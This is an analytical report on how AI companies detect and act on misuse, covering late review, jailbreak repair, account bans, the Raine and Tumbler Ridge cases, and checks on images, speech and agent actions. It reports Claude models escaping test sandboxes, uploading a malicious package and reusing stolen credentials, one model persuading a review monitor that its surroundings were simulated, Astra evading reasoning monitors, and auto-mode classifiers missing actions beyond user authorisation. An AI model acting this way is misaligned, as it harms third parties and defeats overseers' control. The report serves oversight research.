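Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Moderating Harmful Online Content*, modelled a similar problem on social media. They wanted to know whether removing a harmful post within 24 hours, the delay they took from the European Union's Digital Services Act, comes soon enough to matter on a fast platform. In their model, each post provokes further posts, which provoke more in turn. A simple version gives the share of the later posts that a removal prevents:

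$$\text{share prevented} = 2^{-(1-n)\,D/h}$$

Here *D* is the delay before removal, *h* is the time in which half of the direct responses to a post arrive, and *n* is the average number of harmful posts that each post directly provokes. The formula requires *n* to be below 1. It also assumes that responses decline at a steady rate and that removal stops the whole chain, including copies.

Schneider and Rizoiu used a half-life of about 24 minutes for Twitter, which makes a day 60 half-lives. A post with an *n* of 0.5 leads to one further post on average, and removing it after a day prevents almost no further posts. A post with an *n* of 0.98 leads to 49, and removing it after a day still prevents about 21 of them, because the chain keeps renewing itself and lasts much longer. The researchers therefore found that a 24-hour limit can reduce harm from the most harmful content even on fast platforms.

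A private chat answer normally has only one reader, so there is no chain of sharing to interrupt. How much harm later detection can prevent depends on how soon the reader acts on the answer and whether they need more help first. Someone who needs 60 answers spread evenly over eight weeks will have about 11 by the tenth day, so closing the account then would withhold more than 80 percent of them. If the reader posts an answer publicly, it can spread like any other post, but the AI company cannot remove it.

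Arguments for late detection usually focus on the share of harm still to come (*s* in the earlier formula for flagging). The failures described below had more to do with the chance that a review leads to action (*a*).

### The argument from slow weapons projects

The most developed argument for late detection is in Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report. The company assumes that amateurs working on such a weapon would need to make dozens of queries over weeks or months, using a jailbreak that works on nearly every question in the subject and keeps working for as long as the project lasts.

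During those weeks Anthropic can find the jailbreak in several ways. It runs its stronger offline classifiers, pays outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that works across the subject, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Attackers also leave traces before they succeed. In the company's public test, the four people who got answers to all eight forbidden questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

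A long harmful project also gives a mediocre monitor many chances to detect it. Suppose an offline classifier recognises only one in ten of the harmful exchanges that got past the live check, and that its mistakes are independent. It would miss all of 30 such exchanges only about 4 percent of the time. A live check with the same detection rate would block about three of the 30 answers and let the user keep the rest, unless the operator also acted against the account. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again.

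Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 6 to 11 days of an eight-week project. This is the company's judgement, not a measurement. Someone could easily make dozens of queries in six days, so the argument depends on people needing help at times they can't plan, such as when an experiment fails. It also depends on jailbroken answers being worse than ordinary ones, which Anthropic's tests often found.

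The company acknowledges that a non-expert might quickly get a complete plan from the model and then carry it out over months without further help. It thinks this is less likely than sustained use but says it can't be confident. If this happened, as with any threat that requires only a little guidance, the review would begin after the model had given most of the help.

### Repairing the classifier

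Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can train its classifiers to recognise it. A language model writes many variations on the attack, a technique called jailbreak proliferation, and the classifiers learn from them. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written to attack an earlier system and split them by date into an earlier and a later set. Training a classifier on variations of the earlier set reduced the share of successful attacks in the later set from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

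Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic says fixes that need no major change to the system typically take one to ten days. An attack that exposes a deeper weakness could take weeks or months to fix. These periods all start when the company learns of the attack, so a quick repair does little good if the jailbreak has already gone unnoticed for a month.

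The test probably overstates the method's effectiveness somewhat, because the later attacks came from the same testing programme as the earlier ones and many must have resembled them. Anthropic says elsewhere that the technique works less well on attacks unlike those in the training data. Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Rapid Response*, found the same pattern. Given one example of each type of attack, their best version cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar ones.

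Repairs can also make a classifier block more harmless text. In Anthropic's test, the share of advanced biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought that training on more harmless biology would reverse most of the increase. Until then, biologists would have more of their harmless questions blocked to guard against misuse by others. A company that repaired its classifier every week without checking for wrong blocks could end up with one that few scientists would tolerate.

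### Campaigns that companies stopped late

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known success for late detection. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, by what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told the model that the work was defensive and for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. It targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. According to Anthropic, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

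Over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the affected organisations and the authorities. Supporters of review hope it will catch campaigns like this one, which no single request had revealed. But the group had already broken into some of its targets before the company detected it. The warnings could help those organisations find the intruders and limit what they took.

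Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The company banned the accounts, built a classifier for that type of activity and shared technical details with the authorities. The finding came too late to prevent those thefts, but the new classifier may have protected others. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams, hacking and covert propaganda, since it began publishing such cases in February 2024.

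Later reports from both companies show the limits of banning accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It described networks that replaced each banned account with a new one. That same month OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

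A determined group can keep replacing banned accounts. In the example of a monitor that recognises one harmful exchange in ten, a user gets about ten answers before the first detection, so somebody who needs 60 answers would use about six accounts. Replacing them is a serious nuisance for an amateur who has to find a new phone number each time, but not for an organisation that buys accounts in bulk.

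Reviewers also have less time to stop hacking than they would have to stop a weapons project. Claude Code made thousands of requests during the espionage campaign, often several a second, so an intrusion that once took a team weeks might be over before anyone read the first alert.

### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a score above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. By its count, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

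These are allegations, not a court's findings. If they are true, the first flags came more than three months before Adam died, which left time for a person to read the conversations, but the flags served only as a record. The failure would then have been in the step after detection, so a faster or more accurate classifier would not have fixed it.

The complaint also says that the last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, scored zero for self-harm. A check that judged each item separately would therefore have missed the most urgent one. A review of the whole account would have shown the weekly count rising about tenfold, a pattern that a live check on single messages can't detect.

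Reviewers could perhaps read every such conversation, but it would be a large job. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. Reading one conversation from each person, at three minutes per conversation, would take 60,000 hours a week, or 1,500 full-time reviewers. Software could reduce the number of conversations to read by ranking accounts by how fast their flags are increasing.

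OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him.

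The model itself generated those replies, as it does refusals, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safety training can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint quotes that statement and cites test results from OpenAI's documentation. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, correctly handled 100 percent of requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5 percent in tests with several turns.

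OpenAI has since changed how it responds to warning signs. On the day the parents sued, it said that its newer GPT-5 had made progress in avoiding flattery and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). By October, according to its safety summary, it was sending sensitive parts of conversations to better-suited models during the chat. Only its alerts to parents involve anyone outside the conversation, and they reach only families who have linked their accounts, which requires the teenager's consent. The summary doesn't give the number of alerts or describe what parents did after receiving one.

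### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI has confirmed the main events. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). They closed it for breaking the rules but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the police had released the shooter's name.

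How OpenAI reached its decision is in dispute. The Standard cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to act. Lawsuits that victims' families filed in April allege that a safety team had urged managers to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that these complaints allege the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision and said that public relations played no part.

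In either version of events, the software and the reviewers had found the user in time. OpenAI closed her account to prevent her next step, but this failed because she could open another. The ban may even have left OpenAI knowing less about her, since her later conversations were no longer connected to the ones that had worried the reviewers. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, refers to "various accounts" after the ban, whereas OpenAI mentions only one.

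The threshold for calling the police was also badly suited to early detection. A rule that requires an imminent plan excludes an attack eight months away, for which the user may not have chosen a place or a date. It excludes many of the cases in which a warning would leave the most time to act. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the June account to the police. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular reassessment of the thresholds its software uses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

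A looser threshold produces more false alarms, and a wrong referral does far more harm than a wrong flag that a reviewer clears, because it can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the victims' lawyers, mentions a worry that frequent referrals could distress young users.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. Police have said officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how police saw the risk, or they might have just filed it with the earlier concerns.

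*OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the courts on December 7, 2026, to dismiss the cases, arguing that it has no duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The company said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI offers these figures as evidence that the chatbot behaved well, but they also support reviewing conversations later, because 1,800 refusals to one person form a pattern that no single refusal could show. How much of that pattern OpenAI could have seen depends on when the refusals happened and how they were divided between the accounts.

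### Whether monitoring deters anyone

No published study appears to measure whether monitoring deters people from misusing chatbots. The closest evidence comes from social media, where *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) examined 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software deleted comments that scored above a threshold, so the researchers could compare comments just above it with nearly identical ones just below.

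After Facebook deleted people's comments, they commented less and broke the rules less often. The drop in rule-breaking lasted longer, so deletion seems to have discouraged rule-breaking more than participation. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, other participants also broke the rules less. Hiding a comment, a milder step, had no clear effect.

This suggests that people respond to enforcement they notice. Users will usually notice a blocked prompt or a closed account, but they can't see a flag in a log, so flagging could deter only people who had heard about the monitoring some other way. The comparison with chatbots is also loose because most rude commenters act on impulse and may want to keep their standing in a group, while someone planning a crime in a private chat has no audience and may not care about losing the account.

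The individual cases are discouraging. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned after a ban, and so did the networks of fraudulent accounts. But people who gave up after a first warning, or never tried, do not appear in case reports. Some people deterred by monitoring may have moved to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company reviews anything. Their move would look like successful deterrence in the company's figures, even though it prevented no harm.

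Monitoring can also deter harmless use. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell after the June 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance. A pharmacy customer who believes that strangers read the log might not ask the assistant about an overdose, even though that customer may need an answer more than any other user.

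An AI company could measure deterrence much as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did. It would compare users who scored just above the threshold for a warning with users who scored just below it, and count how many in each group tried something harmful in the following months. It would also have to look for new accounts, because users who continued under a different name would otherwise be counted as having stopped.

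### Which cases become public

AI companies decide which of their investigations to publish. A company has good reasons to release a report on a foreign espionage group, because the report advertises its detection and warns other possible victims. It has much less reason to publish an investigation that found nothing, or one that led it to close an innocent customer's account.

Failures usually come to light in some other way. Raine's parents learned of his conversations because they searched his devices after he died, and they argue in their complaint that ChatGPT's part in his death would otherwise have stayed hidden. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the provincial government was still trying to get the shooter's chat history seven months after the attack. The attorney general complained that OpenAI would not hand it over, Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat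 history* (2026). A California judge has since ordered the conversations made public, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). When a failure causes a smaller harm, such as a wrong dose that makes a child ill, people will rarely check the logs.

Counting the published cases on each side would therefore be a poor way to measure how well review works. Even with complete records, nobody would know what a banned user would have done without the ban. Suppose one in 1,000 people flagged for violent plans would go on to attack someone, and that a warning to the police halves the risk. A study would need about 47,000 flagged people in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. It would also have to withhold warnings about one group, which no company could defend.

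Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. Companies could make some useful measurements without waiting for rare disasters. They could report the time from the first harmful exchange to the flag, from the flag to a human decision, and from the decision to any action, along with the share of banned users they later found under another name. Anthropic already uses its offline monitors to estimate how often harmful exchanges get past its live classifiers and how often those classifiers block harmless ones. If companies published such figures regularly, outsiders could tell whether a company's reviewers find misuse too late or the company finds it in time but does too little.

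## Images, speech and agent actions

If companies check answers late mainly because they stream them, we would expect them to block outputs before delivery more often when the output arrives whole, as a picture or a computer command does. We would expect this least often with live speech, because a listener hears each word as soon as the system produces it.

### Pictures and videos

OpenAI checks both the request and the finished picture, and can block at either stage. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the product's safety tests, classifiers can block a request before it reaches the image model. A separate safety model then checks the text and any pictures the user supplied, and finally the new image before the user sees it.

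To test these checks, OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to produce forbidden content, without letting the checks block them. An automated grader identified the images that broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of those each check would have caught. In "thinking" mode, the model can reason and search the web before generating an image.

| Mode | Forbidden images | Prompt check caught | Image check caught | At least one caught | Both missed |
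|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

In standard mode, the prompt check alone would have let through 156 of the 685 forbidden images. The image check alone would have let through 87, and the two together 27. In thinking mode, the prompt check caught fewer than half of the forbidden images. OpenAI trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so the forbidden images that remained probably came from prompts whose purpose was harder to detect.

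The two checks also failed mostly independently of each other. If their failures had been unrelated, about 20 images in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode would have got past both checks, close to the actual 27 and 58. As with text, a disguised prompt can still lead to an output that looks harmful.

Some forbidden pictures still get through. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a British AI security company, slightly altered a popular joke prompt and got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT. The prompt looked harmless, so the main defence was the image check, which failed to block them. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

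OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same arrangement for the next version, plus a check that analyzes the user's pictures and instructions together to spot malicious edits. With one of version 2.5's two models, 1.09 percent of adversarial prompts resulted in a forbidden image being shown, compared with 1.64 percent for version 2.0 on the same test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

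The subject of the picture mattered more. Among prompts that did not end in a harmless picture, about one in 170 sexual prompts produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with more than one in five prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in a picture, but the harm in a diagram or a fake document often depends on what somebody plans to do with it.

OpenAI took the same approach to video. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the output check runs after the model has generated the whole video and covers the frames, a description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. Depending on the category, it blocked from 95.1 percent (violence and gore) to 99.7 percent (self-harm) of forbidden videos. It also wrongly blocked 0.9 to 5.4 percent of harmless videos, with the highest rate for self-harm. The prompts came from people trying to break the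 system, so ordinary users would probably see fewer wrong blocks.

Holding back an image until it has been checked barely affects the user, who has nothing to look at until the image is finished. In a hypothetical case where an image takes 20 seconds to generate and 2 seconds to check, the user waits 22 seconds instead of 20. Holding back a text answer, by contrast, takes away several seconds in which the user could have been reading it. A product that showed rough previews during generation would face the same problem as streamed text, since a forbidden image may be recognisable long before it is sharp.

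Besides blocking finished images, OpenAI reviews image conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts. For Sora 2, it relied partly on user reports and human review, because some misuse, such as scams and impersonation, depends on context outside the video.

### Live speech

An application can remove text from a screen before a slow reader reaches it, but it can't take back words it has already spoken. The experiment with virtual agents suggested that silence is also more awkward in a conversation than on a screen.

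In July 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new voice system, GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks both sides of the conversation during the call. When it detects a possible problem, it can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. This is a parallel check, but it can respond in more ways than most text filters can.

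OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the model decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. According to an OpenAI account of the system, its engineers also keep the audio on a separate fast path so that a slow tool or database can't stall it. A check that held every second of speech for approval would work against both design choices.

At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a check that reacts one second late lets through two or three more words. A text model writing 80 tokens a second would put about 60 more words on the screen in that time, but the customer would have read only a few of them, whereas she hears every spoken word. "Take four tablets" takes little more than a second to say, so even a quick interruption could come too late at the pharmacy. OpenAI doesn't publish the time between a harmful phrase and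 the interruption.

An older kind of voice assistant could check more of its answer before speaking, because the answer was written as text first. The original ChatGPT Voice, for example, used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write the answer and a third to read it aloud. At 80 tokens a second, a chunk of 50 tokens takes about 0.6 seconds to write and about 15 seconds to say, so after the first chunk a check would rarely cause a pause. OpenAI moved away from this design because the replies were slow and stilted and information was lost between models, but the change also removed a convenient place to check the output.

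GPT-Live still has such a place when it passes a difficult question to another model, such as GPT-5.5, and waits for the result. OpenAI applies that model's safeguards to the work.

When a live check can only interrupt, more depends on how the model was trained. OpenAI tested its voice models on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, choosing cases that earlier models had handled badly. The main GPT-Live model responded safely in 96 percent of the self-harm cases, up from 89 percent for its predecessor. In cases of emotional reliance on the AI, the rate fell from 88 to 82 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, since the test cases were chosen to be hard. Still, an interruption is a poor remedy for emotional reliance, because it builds up over many pleasant conversations.

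### Commands that an agent gives

An agent acts by writing tool calls, which are instructions for ordinary software to do things such as run a command, send an email or pay for an order. The model writes each call token by token, like any other output, but the software doesn't act until the call is complete. A check can therefore examine the whole call before it takes effect, and the only delay is the time the check takes.

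The case for checking first is also stronger for agent actions than for most text. If the pharmacy's agent deletes a patient's record or emails it to a stranger, a message on the screen afterward won't undo the harm. But checking each complete call before it runs can still miss a harmful plan spread across several calls. Downloading a customer list and uploading a file, for example, can each look routine even when together they leak the list.

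Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether to allow each risky action before it runs. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't sway it towards approving an action.

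The classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick yes or no, wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second reasons about the calls the first flags, and it cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent. But adding it also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 percent to 17 percent (about nine cases). In 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

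If 0.4 percent of calls are wrongly blocked, an agent that makes 500 checked calls would have about two blocked by mistake. Each mistake does little harm, because the agent learns the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. The software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *B* in the earlier formula is therefore small, so the operator can block on weaker suspicion than it could with a customer's question.

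Some actions skip the classifier. Reading a file can't change anything, so the software allows it. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files. This reduces delay and reserves the classifier for actions that are harder to reverse. Anthropic thus relies on later review for some tool calls and blocks others in advance. Streaming can't explain this difference, because all tool calls arrive whole.

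The classifier does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation and blocked 19.8 percent of the acceptable ones. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own test. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

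### When a person has to approve

An operator can also make the user the last check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It asked in 91.0 percent of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. Among critical actions, the rate was 100 percent for financial transactions and changes to who can open a document, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages.

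These confirmations come from the model's training, so they can fail in the same way as a refusal. OpenAI added a separate safeguard called Watch Mode for sensitive websites, such as banking or email sites. The software pauses the agent on these sites if the user stops paying attention or leaves the conversation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on confirmations, so they were still part of OpenAI's testing that year.

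OpenAI's figures show how often the agent asks the user a question, but not whether the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

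The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a programmer at work. But in ordinary use people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, which suggests that many approve out of habit. If the pharmacy's staff did the same, an agent that asked before every payment would still make most of the wrong ones, even though the staff could have blocked them.

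Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. It still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI instead uses a system of classifiers that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions and automatically stops work that may be unauthorised. OpenAI says users of ChatGPT and Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue, but tasks run through the API stop. The monitoring covers all customer tool use with Astra, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "significant compute cost".

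OpenAI describes the aim as rapid detection and containment, so it is unclear whether the monitor always acts before a tool call runs. OpenAI warns that the system may stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security, but does not say in its announcements how often this happens. It also acknowledges there that Astra can sometimes evade monitors of its reasoning when testers tell it to try.

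### How Anthropic found its test incidents

Anthropic's own security tests lacked a reliable check of this kind in the first half of 2026. Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had run them without their usual safeguards against hacking.

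Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its records, not through an alarm. It started the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company went through 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by July 24, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

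The first search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It had found the earliest of the first three incidents about three months after it happened, and it found the fourth after about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

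Even a much faster response can come too late to prevent harm from an agent's action. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed and run it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to access a security company's infrastructure.

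Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had many chances to intervene. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

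Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its other safeguards. The hacking classifiers that protect its public models would have stopped all three within the first 7,000 tokens, in effect blocking them at the prompt, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Auto mode would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the actions of an internal research model, whose work looked like an ordinary exercise.

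The software for later review flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the share rose to about 50 percent. This supports auto mode's practice of ignoring the agent's explanations. But a model's reasoning may also reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

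### How much streaming explains

The pattern mostly fits the streaming explanation, most clearly for speech. Sora 2 generates speech as part of a video, and OpenAI checks a transcript so it can block the speech before delivering the finished video. GPT-Live speaks in a live conversation, and OpenAI checks its words while the user is listening and interrupts them if necessary. The products differ in other ways, though, since people make videos to share and voice chats are usually private.

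Portkey's text gateway is an even closer match, because it can block an answer only when streaming is off. Turning streaming on or off doesn't change the severity of the harm or the law.

But streaming can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft and AWS hold streamed text for checking by default, and OpenAI holds some text answers about biology and cybersecurity that it could stream. Anthropic's tool calls arrived whole during its tests, yet nothing reliably blocked the dangerous ones, apparently because everyone believed the targets were fictional. The expected severity of the harm and how easily somebody could undo it fit these cases better.

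Legal exposure may also explain some of the strictness about pictures and video. OpenAI ran dedicated classifiers for child sexual abuse material on Sora's output, and it scans business customers' use as well unless they meet strict criteria. At launch it also blocked videos of real people who had not consented. A fake video can harm someone who never used the product and may sue, whereas a wrong answer in a private chat mainly affects the person who asked. OpenAI does not explain in its system cards how much weight it gave to the law, the harm itself or the convenience of checking a finished file. All three are reasons to block an image of child abuse before delivery, so the strictest cases are the least useful for working out how much each reason mattered.
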